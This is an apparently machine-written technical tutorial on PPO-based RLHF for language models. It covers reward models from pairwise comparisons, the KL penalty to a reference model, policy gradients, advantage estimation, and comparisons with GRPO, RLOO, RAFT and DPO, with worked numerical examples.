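# Proximal Policy Optimization for language models: preferring highly rated responses while staying near the original model

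## Background: a language model, a rating and a starting point

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of the text it produces. People compare responses, a second network learns to predict their choices, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm then changes the language model to make responses with high predicted ratings more probable. The first large systems of this kind used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a general-purpose algorithm from 2017 that researchers had already applied to video games and simulated robotics. Training also includes a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its original version.

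### Responses and their probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (50,257 of them for GPT-2, the model in the earliest experiments below). The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats, usually until it draws a token that marks the end. A response is the whole text that comes out for one prompt. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

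$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, and $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the response. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9 has probability $0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.27$. Long responses have very small probabilities. For example, a response of a hundred tokens with probability 0.5 each has probability of about $8\times10^{-31}$. The mathematics of RLHF therefore almost always uses logarithms and ratios of probabilities instead of the raw values.

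The probabilities the model assigns to all possible responses to a prompt add up to one, so training can make some responses more likely only by making others less likely. If the second token in the short example goes from 0.5 to 0.6, the probability of the response rises from 0.27 to 0.324. The other possible tokens in that position together lose 0.1, and the responses that contain them there together become less likely. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. In the RLHF literature, the policy is the language model under training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

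### Three stages

The standard method comes from InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors as labelers and trained the model in three stages.

1. Supervised fine-tuning. Labelers wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This stage had about 13,000 training prompts.
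2. Reward modelling. Labelers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. The researchers then trained a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, to predict the rankings.
3. Reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model answered prompts from a set of about 31,000 that carried no human labels at all. The reward model scored each answer, and PPO adjusted the language model in the light of the scores.

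In the third stage, the policy trains on the reward model's predictions of what labelers would have preferred, and no person rates anything. "Highly rated" in this literature nearly always means highly rated by the reward model.

One copy of the model from the first stage becomes the policy, which training continues to change. Another stays frozen as the reference model, and the penalty measures how far the policy has moved from it. The reward model also starts from a fine-tuned model. Ouyang and colleagues removed the layer that outputs token probabilities and trained the network to output a score instead. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, partly because training a reward model at the larger size could be unstable.

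### From comparisons to scores

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people for comparisons, although a mark out of ten would be simpler, because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had the same problem with text when they asked labelers for a number in early experiments. On synthetic tasks, they found that comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

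A comparison only gives a winner, though, and reinforcement learning needs a number for each response. The bridge is a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap between the two scores, through the logistic function:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

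A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88% and a gap of 3 about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points estimates the chance that one beats the other.

Training the reward model means finding scores under which the labelers' actual choices look probable. For a pair in which the labeler preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

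$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}}$$

Suppose the reward model scores $y_1$ one point above $y_2$. If the labeler preferred $y_1$, the loss is 0.31, and training on the pair moves the scores slightly further apart. If the labeler preferred $y_2$, the loss is 1.31, and training moves the scores closer together. The gradient with respect to the score gap is nearly three times as large in the second case (0.73 against 0.27), because its size equals the probability the model gave to the outcome that didn't happen. Over many pairs, some of them contradictory, these opposing changes balance when the gap matches how often people prefer one kind of response to the other. Ouyang and colleagues turned each ranking into all the pairs it contains, which is 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine.

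Labelers often disagree about which of two responses is better. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair of responses had the same reward gap and labelers chose independently, that rate would correspond to a gap of about 1.6 points, so a one-point gap is a noticeable but far from decisive difference in quality.

Under this formula, comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the field for statisticians. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted their scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero. Because each comparison concerns a single prompt, one could even add a different constant to the scores for each prompt and still fit the data equally well. If two responses to the same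 prompt score 2 and 1, the reward model rates the first as better, but the same scores mean much less when the responses are to different prompts.

The formula also makes assumptions that people don't quite meet. It assumes that a rater's chance of making a mistake approaches zero as the gap grows, but real raters sometimes press the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. The formula also treats all raters as if they shared a single set of preferences, which Liu and colleagues list among the method's open statistical problems.

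### The objective

In words, the aim of the third stage is this: make the average score of the policy's responses as high as possible, after subtracting a charge for how much more probable those responses have become than they were under the reference model. As a formula:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\Bigl\{\mathbb{E}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\bigr]\Bigr\}$$

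The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over prompts from a dataset $D$ and responses drawn from the policy $\pi$. The reference model is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. If the policy makes a response twice as probable as the reference model does, the penalty is $\beta\times 0.69$ reward points, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. The difference between the two logarithms equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Averaged over the policy's own responses, it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, expressed in nats.

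Without the penalty, the formula no longer depends on the original model. The best policy then puts all its probability on whatever text scores highest, whether or not it reads as English. The reward model learned from comparisons between fairly ordinary responses, so its scores for very strange ones are extrapolation. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues used a classifier's estimate that a passage was positive in tone as the reward, and they expected that optimizing it without a constraint would produce incoherent text.

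If we remove the score instead, training leaves the policy unchanged. The penalty term has a maximum of zero, which the policy reaches when it matches the reference model exactly, and it already does so at the start of training.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It helps prevent the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues give a third reason for their style tasks. They asked labelers to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The reference model, not the ratings, therefore defined that part of the task.

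The formula states a goal, and PPO is one procedure for pursuing it. Any such procedure has to work out how much each token contributed to the score, because the policy picks one token at a time while the reward model scores the whole response. An RLHF setup already includes the policy, the reward model and the frozen reference model, as Lambert explains in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. PPO adds a value model, which predicts the expected score of a partly written response. PPO uses those predictions to estimate each token's advantage, which is how much better the result was than expected at that point.

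### Where the parts came from

The penalty predates the use of human ratings for text. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained networks to write melodies and propose drug-like molecules. They wrote the rewards by hand, using rules of music theory for the melodies, but did not trust these rules to capture everything that makes a melody good. So they kept a fixed copy of the network trained on real data and penalized KL divergence from it. Their objective was the expected reward divided by a constant $c$, minus the KL divergence. Multiplying this by $c$ gives the formula above, with $c$ in place of $\beta$. They borrowed the idea from KL control, a branch of control theory, and optimized the objective with algorithms related to Q-learning, a different family from PPO.

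Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips from Atari games and simulated robots, and trained a reward model on their preferences. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons. They trained their policies with A2C and TRPO instead of PPO. Their objective had no penalty for distance from an original model. Such a penalty would have had little use, because the policies started from random weights and had no earlier skill to preserve.

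A pretrained language model has something to preserve. To fine-tune one, Ziegler and colleagues combined human comparisons, a KL penalty taken from Jaques and colleagues, and PPO as the optimizer. They trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarize articles. Labelers picked the best of four responses, which requires a four-competitor version of the Bradley–Terry formula. They also rescaled the scores to have a variance of one on the original model's responses. This changes what $\beta$ means, since doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving $\beta$. Values of $\beta$ from different papers are therefore comparable only if the scores are on the same scale.

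Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, with models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. They penalized the policy for moving away from a model that had already learned to summarize by imitation, and they gave the value model its own weights so that its training would not damage the policy. Ouyang and colleagues then trained InstructGPT with the same method on prompts that customers submitted through OpenAI's API. Because some of the model's other abilities declined during RLHF, they also tried adding a third term to the objective, which rewards the policy for assigning high probability to ordinary pretraining text.

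### PPO in 2026

PPO is no longer the default. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that early RLHF relied mostly on PPO, and that the open-source community largely dropped value models after DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO draws several responses to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average, which avoids the memory use and trouble of a value model. *WildTrace* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (with GRPO as the example) and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) as the usual parts of current training recipes. DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but it is derived from the same penalized objective as above.

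Interest in value models has since returned, mostly for long tasks. Wei and colleagues compared PPO's and GRPO's methods of estimating advantages in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO's method generally did better when each update used few responses. GRPO's caught up at between 256 and about 1,000 responses per update on short mathematics problems, and at about 2,000 on long tasks in a computer terminal, though the terminal result rests on one training run per setting. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives reasons for training a coding agent with PPO, including that a value model makes it possible to penalize a single bad tool call instead of the whole session. *T1* (2026) also uses PPO to train a terminal agent, with a value model as large as the policy.

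The KAT-Coder rewards come from software tests, fixed rules and a model acting as judge, rather than from labelers ranking answers. Liu and colleagues still call PPO an important baseline in open-source work on training from human preferences, but their example, Llama 2, dates from 2023. Lambert reports that the penalty became less common as attention moved from human ratings to tasks with checkable answers, and that many reasoning recipes switch it off entirely.

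## Raising the probability of highly rated responses

Training changes a language model's parameters in small steps. At each step, the software computes a derivative for each parameter, which measures how a small change in that parameter would affect the loss. Together, these derivatives form the gradient, which gives the direction of the step. Supervised fine-tuning can use this method directly because the probability the model gives to a human-written answer is a smooth function of its parameters.

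The policy can't be trained by differentiating the rating directly. The reward model scores a finished text, which the policy produces by drawing tokens at random. Suppose a small change in the policy's parameters raises the probability of the word "good" at some position from 0.30 to 0.31. The policy still draws either "good" or another token there, and the score of any particular text stays the same, so the derivative of that score with respect to the parameters is zero. But the probability of producing each text does change smoothly with the parameters. Policy gradient methods, which include PPO, work with these probabilities.

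### From scores to a gradient

For a single prompt $x$, and leaving out the penalty for now, the policy's average score is

$$J(\theta)=\sum_{y}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and the sum runs over all possible responses. Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, so the gradient is

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\sum_{y} r(x,y)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Nobody can compute this sum. With GPT-2's vocabulary there are about $10^{470}$ possible sequences of a hundred tokens. An average over the policy's own responses would be easy to estimate from a few draws, but in such an average each term carries a factor $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, and that factor is missing here. A rule from calculus supplies it. The derivative of $\log f$ is the derivative of $f$ divided by $f$, so

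$$\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Putting this into the sum gives the policy gradient:

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The term $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction in which to move the parameters to make response $y$ more probable. We draw some responses, score them, and move the parameters in each response's direction in proportion to its score. Taking the logarithm divides the gradient of a response's probability by that probability, which corrects for how often the response is drawn. A response with probability 0.01 appears about once in a hundred draws, so its gradient is multiplied by a hundred. The simplest algorithm that uses this expression, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) build up PPO and its successors from the same expression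 in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*.

Because a response's probability is a product over its tokens, its logarithm is a sum, and the gradient splits up the same way:

$$\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Making a response more probable therefore means making each of its tokens more probable given the tokens before it. The method uses the score only as a multiplier, so it needs no derivative of the reward model. The same code works if the score comes from a software test or directly from a person.

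### Why the score needs a baseline

Suppose the policy can write only three responses to a prompt, each with probability 1/3, and they score 7, 8 and 9. Because all three scores are positive, the update raises the probability of whichever response the software draws. If a small batch contains only the response that scored 7, the update makes the worst response more likely and the two better ones less likely, since the probabilities add up to one. The error eventually corrects itself, because the update is larger for a score of 9 than for a score of 7, but this takes many draws.

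If we first subtract the mean score of 8, the multipliers become −1, 0 and +1. Drawing the worst response then lowers its probability, drawing the middle one changes nothing, and drawing the best one raises its probability.

The improvement is easy to calculate if each response has one parameter (a logit) and a softmax turns the three logits into probabilities. With raw scores, drawing the response rated 7 raises its logit by 4.67 times the step size and lowers the other two by 2.33 times the step size each. With the baseline, the same draw lowers its logit by 0.67 and raises the others by 0.33 each, in the same units. Averaged over the three possible draws, both versions change the logits by the same amounts: −0.33 for the worst response, 0 for the middle one and +0.33 for the best. But the variance of a single-draw estimate is 193 times larger with raw scores.

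The averages agree for any baseline $b$ that doesn't depend on the response drawn:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[b\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]=b\sum_y\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla 1=0$$

The first step uses the log-derivative rule backwards, and the last step uses the fact that the probabilities add up to one. The baseline may differ from prompt to prompt. It may also depend on the tokens written so far, since the same argument applies to each next-token choice.

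Subtracting a baseline also removes any arbitrary constant that the reward model may add to every score for a given prompt. The simplest form of the advantage is the score minus the expected score for that prompt.

### One score for hundreds of tokens

The advantage of a whole response doesn't show which part of the response earned it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. If a 300-token answer is fine apart from one false date and scores one point below average, the update lowers the probability of all 300 tokens. The harmless tokens also appear in better responses, which raise their probability again, so the errors eventually cancel, but until then they add noise. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) note in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that the problem gets worse as the time horizon grows, because the effect of each action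 is mixed up with the effects of earlier and later ones.

The remedy is an advantage for each token. Let $V$ be the average score the policy would get if it finished the response from a given point. The advantage of an action is the expected result after taking it minus the expected result before choosing. In a robot simulation the result of an action may be uncertain, but adding a token to a text always gives the same longer text. So if the only reward is the final score, a token's true advantage is just the change it makes to the expected score:

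$$A_t=V(x,y_1,\dots,y_t)-V(x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

For the last token, the actual score replaces the first term. In the answer with the false date, most tokens would have an advantage near zero, and the date would have a large negative one. Schulman and colleagues say that using the true advantage as the multiplier gives almost the lowest possible variance.

### The value model and generalized advantage estimation

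Nobody knows $V$ exactly. One could estimate it by finishing the response many times from each of the 300 positions, but that would take a lot of computation. PPO instead uses the forecasts of its value model, which is usually trained to minimize the squared difference between each forecast and a target computed from what happened afterwards.

The value model differs from the reward model, which scores complete responses and stays fixed during this stage. The value model predicts the score from an incomplete response, and it has to keep training because the right prediction depends on how the current policy would continue. The same half-written sentence can have a higher expected score later in training, once the policy has become better at finishing it.

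With a perfect value model, the change in forecast would be enough. With an imperfect one there is a choice about how far to trust it. At one extreme, the software compares the forecasts just before and just after a token. At the other, it ignores later forecasts and compares the forecast before the token with the score that the finished response actually received. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the method in the paper by Schulman and colleagues, mixes these two and everything in between. It begins with the one-step change in forecast:

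$$\delta_t=r_t+V_{t+1}-V_t$$

Here $V_t$ is the value model's forecast before token $t$, and $r_t$ is the reward that arrives with that token. Shen and colleagues describe the usual arrangement for language models, in which the reward model's score arrives with the last token and earlier tokens receive only their share of the penalty. After the last token nothing remains to forecast, so the next $V$ is zero. GAE then adds up the present change and all later ones, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ per token:

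$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\delta_{t+2}+\dots+\lambda^{\,n-t}\delta_n$$

The original formula has a second factor, $\gamma$, which discounts delayed rewards. Lambert explains that RLHF implementations almost always set it to 1 because the score is for the whole response and there is no reason to give its early tokens less weight.

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the policy draws four tokens: "It", "is", "Sydney" and the marker that ends the response. The reward model gives the finished answer a score of −1.0. The forecasts before the four tokens are 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and −0.8, and the example leaves out the penalty. It is easiest to work backwards, since each advantage equals its own $\delta_t$ plus $\lambda$ times the advantage of the next token. With $\lambda=0.95$:

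- End marker: $-1.0-(-0.8)=-0.2$
- "Sydney": $(-0.8-1.1)+0.95\times(-0.2)=-2.09$
- "is": $(1.1-1.0)+0.95\times(-2.09)=-1.89$
- "It": $(1.0-1.0)+0.95\times(-1.89)=-1.79$

Other values of $\lambda$ distribute the blame differently:

| Token | Forecast before it | Advantage, λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 1.0 | 0.0 | −0.45 | −1.79 | −2.0 |
| is | 1.0 | +0.1 | −0.90 | −1.89 | −2.0 |
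| Sydney | 1.1 | −1.9 | −2.00 | −2.09 | −2.1 |
| end marker | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.2 |

At $\lambda=0$, nearly all the blame correctly falls on "Sydney". At $\lambda=1$, the two harmless words before it get almost as much. At $\lambda=0.95$, they still get most of that blame because the answer is so short. The weight halves about every 14 tokens, so in a long answer, a word 200 tokens before the mistake would get almost none.

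In this example, $\lambda=0$ looks best only because the value model's forecast fell as soon as the mistake appeared. If the forecast had stayed at 1.1 after "Sydney", then at $\lambda=0$ "Sydney" would get an advantage of 0 and the end marker would get the full −2.1. The policy would learn to avoid ending the answer there but would learn nothing about "Sydney". At $\lambda=1$, "Sydney" would still get −2.1, because that setting uses the real score. A low $\lambda$ therefore reduces noise but adds bias from the value model's errors. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more dangerous than noise, since more samples reduce noise but don't remove bias.

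In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) tested how much of this trade is worth making for language models. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, at $\lambda$ of 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward was highest at 1 and fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased. They argue that a pretrained model already puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so its gradients are less noisy than those of a robot controller that starts from random weights, and there is less to gain from reducing noise further.

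PPO multiplies each token's gradient by its estimated advantage, with a limit (clipping) on how far one batch of responses can move it.

### Doing without a value model

A value model is usually about as large as the policy, and PPO has to train both at the same time. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, adds that the value model's forecasts are hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token gets a score.

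If the software draws several responses to the same prompt, their scores already provide a baseline. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) compares each response with the average of the others:

$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne i}r_j$$

For scores of 7, 8 and 9, the baselines are 8.5, 8 and 7.5, and the advantages are −1.5, 0 and +1.5. Leaving out the response's own score keeps the baseline independent of that response, as the proof above requires. Including it does little harm, because it only multiplies the RLOO advantages by a constant, $(k-1)/k$. In this example, the plain group mean gives advantages of −1, 0 and +1.

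GRPO uses the plain mean and then divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}$$

Subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation turns rewards of 7, 8 and 9 into advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22. Rewards of 7.9, 8.0 and 8.1 become the same advantages, so a difference that may be only noise in the reward model gets as much weight as a large one. When each answer is either right (1) or wrong (0), the division gives rare successes a lot of weight. If one answer in 64 is right, its advantage is 7.9, compared with 1.0 if half are right. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops the division to remove this bias, but notes the drawback that rare successes may be most informative on problems the policy almost never solves.

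Both methods give every token in a response the same advantage. In the Sydney example, all four tokens would get the same negative advantage, and only comparison with other samples, such as "It is Canberra", would distinguish the wrong word from the harmless ones. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 responses per question. Its 7-billion-parameter model's scores rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH set.

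Ahmadian and colleagues compared the methods on human-preference tasks, using GPT-4 in place of human judges, but did not check GPT-4's judgments against people's. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred RLOO's output (with four samples per prompt) to the reference summary 77.9% of the time, against 67.6% for PPO. On dialogue with the Llama model the gap was much larger, 64.1% against 32.0%, but it probably overstates PPO's disadvantage. The PPO model's replies there averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO, which suggests that the PPO run had gone wrong and was not a fair test of value models.

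The formulas also help explain why GRPO needed more responses per update to match PPO in the comparison by Wei and colleagues. GRPO uses group averages, which need many samples to identify which tokens mattered. A value model can learn this once and apply it to new responses, if its predictions are accurate.

### Imitation, best-of-n and preference pairs

Several other training methods raise the probability of good responses. They differ from the policy gradient mainly in where the text comes from and what multiplies its gradient.

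Supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers uses the same term, $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, with a multiplier of 1 for every answer. These answers can contain things the policy would never have produced. But training only on good examples provides no way to lower the probability of a specific bad response, and the policy also learns the demonstrators' mistakes. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that models trained only by imitation generally do worse than those that go on to reinforcement learning, partly because the reward model can lead the policy to responses better than the demonstrations.

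Plain best-of-n sampling draws n responses, scores them with the reward model, and shows the user the best one, without training the policy. RAFT fine-tunes the policy on the best response and discards the rest. For scores of 7, 8 and 9, its multipliers are 0, 0 and 1, so the response that scored 7 loses probability only because the one that scored 9 gains some. RAFT's multipliers also don't depend on how far apart the scores are. With scores of 8.00, 8.00 and 8.01, the last response still gets a multiplier of 1, while RLOO would give it an advantage of 0.01.

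RAFT depends on picking the best response, so errors in the scores should hurt it more than RLOO. Ahmadian and colleagues added random noise to the reward and found that RAFT's performance fell more than RLOO's at the two higher noise levels. RAFT also used samples less efficiently, since RLOO with two samples per prompt matched or beat RAFT with four.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on stored pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, so it needs no fresh samples. As with imitation, the responses can come from any source. Training widens the gap between their log-probabilities, measured relative to the reference model. Because the loss depends only on this gap, it can fall even when the preferred response becomes less likely. This happens, for example, if training lowers the log-probability of the preferred response by 1 and that of the rejected one by 3. By contrast,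 a policy gradient step on a response with a positive advantage is meant to make that response more probable.

### Good responses that the policy never draws

The policy gradient is an average over the policy's own responses, so an update can directly reinforce only the responses that were sampled. If the policy produces an excellent answer to some prompt once in a million draws, the chance of seeing it in a group of 64 responses is about 0.006%. If it doesn't appear, the update contains no term for it. Its probability can still change, because it shares parameters and opening words with responses that did appear, but that change doesn't depend on how highly the reward model would have scored it.

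The problem is most severe when answers are scored only as right or wrong. If all the responses in a group fail, every score equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the group contributes nothing to the update apart from any penalty. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore uses a variant of GRPO called DAPO, which keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect response. Learned reward models rarely give exact ties, so with a group of poor answers, the update still raises the probability of the least bad one.

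Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models solved more with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, an original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9% ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning had greatly increased how often the models produced solutions they could already find, but had made some rarer solutions harder to find. Results were similar across six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and RLOO.

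A model can reach the right number by wrong reasoning, so Yue and colleagues checked by hand the hardest GSM8K problems that each model solved. The untrained model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25, so lucky guessing was not the main explanation for the untrained model's success on these problems.

A smaller test in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It used 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong when it always chose its most probable token, and got right after reinforcement learning. When the original model sampled its answers at random instead, it solved all 29 within 64 attempts, and an average of 23.5% of attempts succeeded. Because these solutions were never rare, the result is better evidence of what typical gains consist of than of the limit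 on what reinforcement learning can add. The same paper found that 2,000 further training steps in a separate run raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, which it describes as a modest but real gain in reasoning.

These experiments all used checkable answers, and the limit may be less strict with human ratings. Suppose a good answer needs three unusual steps, each with probability 0.01, so the policy writes it about once in a million draws. A right-or-wrong test gives no credit for the first step alone. A reward model might score answers containing that step slightly higher, and training can then make the first step common, followed by the second. If both reach a probability of 0.5, the whole answer turns up about once in 400 draws. This requires the reward model to give credit for partial progress, and that credit to be deserved.

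If the model doesn't produce good responses itself, they have to come from another source. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's output, did expand the range of problems the trained model could solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) combines distillation with reinforcement learning. Its method finds problems at the edge of what the model can solve, uses a teacher's guidance on a small number of them until some attempts succeed, and then continues with reinforcement learning. This improved pass@256 more consistently than reinforcement learning alone. Supervised fine-tuning on labelers' answers plays a similar role in RLHF by making good responses common enough for PPO to sample and reinforce.

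## Staying near the original model: the KL penalty

The penalty in the objective is β times the KL divergence from the reference model. As a sum over the possible responses to one prompt, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\bigl[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\bigr]$$

The reference model stays frozen, unlike the sampling model, which PPO uses for clipping and replaces with every new batch.

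### A calculation with two responses

Suppose the reference model can give only two responses to a prompt, A and B, each with probability 0.5. Training then moves the policy to 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. A has become 1.6 times as probable, and the natural logarithm of 1.6 is 0.470. B has become 0.4 times as probable, which gives −0.916. The divergence is

$$0.8\times0.470+0.2\times(-0.916)=0.193\ \text{nats}$$

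With β = 0.1, the KL penalty for this change is 0.019 reward points. The sum is never negative, although single terms can be, as B's is here.

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. If every response the policy writes is about 2.72 times as probable as it was under the reference model, the divergence is one nat. The scale is logarithmic, so at 6 nats the policy's responses are on (geometric) average about 400 times as probable as under the reference model, and at 10 nats about 22,000 times.

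A KL divergence in nats is hard to interpret without the length of the responses, because the divergence for a whole response is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. Ten nats spread over 24 tokens make the average token about 1.5 times as probable as it was under the original model. Over 500 tokens, the same ten nats make it only about 1.02 times as probable.

### Adding is expensive and dropping is cheap

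The divergence changes if the two models swap distributions. If the reference model gives A probability 0.99 and B 0.01, and the policy moves to 0.5 each, the divergence is 1.61 nats. If the reference model has 0.5 each and the policy moves to 0.99 and 0.01, it is 0.64 nats. The difference grows as the rare response becomes rarer. Raising a response from one in a million to one in two produces a divergence of 6.2 nats, but removing a response that the reference model wrote half the time produces at most 0.69 nats.

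If the policy stops producing responses that made up a share $p$ of the reference model's output, and scales up the probabilities of the others in proportion, the KL divergence is $-\log(1-p)$. Removing a tenth of the output gives a divergence of 0.11 nats, and removing nine tenths gives 2.3.

One reason Stiennon and colleagues gave for the penalty is that it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering. The penalty is very large if the policy writes one exact text every time. If that text has a hundred tokens and the reference model gave each of them probability 0.5, the penalty is 69 nats. But it is only 0.69 nats if the policy drops half of the kinds of answer it used to give and keeps varying the wording of the rest, so the penalty does much less to prevent this narrower loss of variety.

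Papers differ on which KL divergence they call "reverse". *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for the divergence in the objective, whereas *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) uses it for the one with the reference model first. Below, the latter is called "the opposite divergence". It penalizes the trained model heavily for dropping responses the reference model gives and lightly for adding new ones.

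### The best policy under the penalty

The penalized objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, multiply the reference model's probability of every response by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the total before rescaling. To see that no policy does better, take logarithms and solve for the score:

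$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\bigl[\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\log Z(x)\bigr]$$

Putting this into the objective in place of the score cancels the reference model, and what remains is

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when the policy equals $\pi^*$. This proof appears in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), a paper on simulating reinforcement learning for agents whose weights can't be accessed. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives the same formula using a Lagrange multiplier to make the probabilities sum to one.

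The formula is easiest to read as a statement about two responses to the same prompt. Dividing one probability by the other removes $Z(x)$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\times\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

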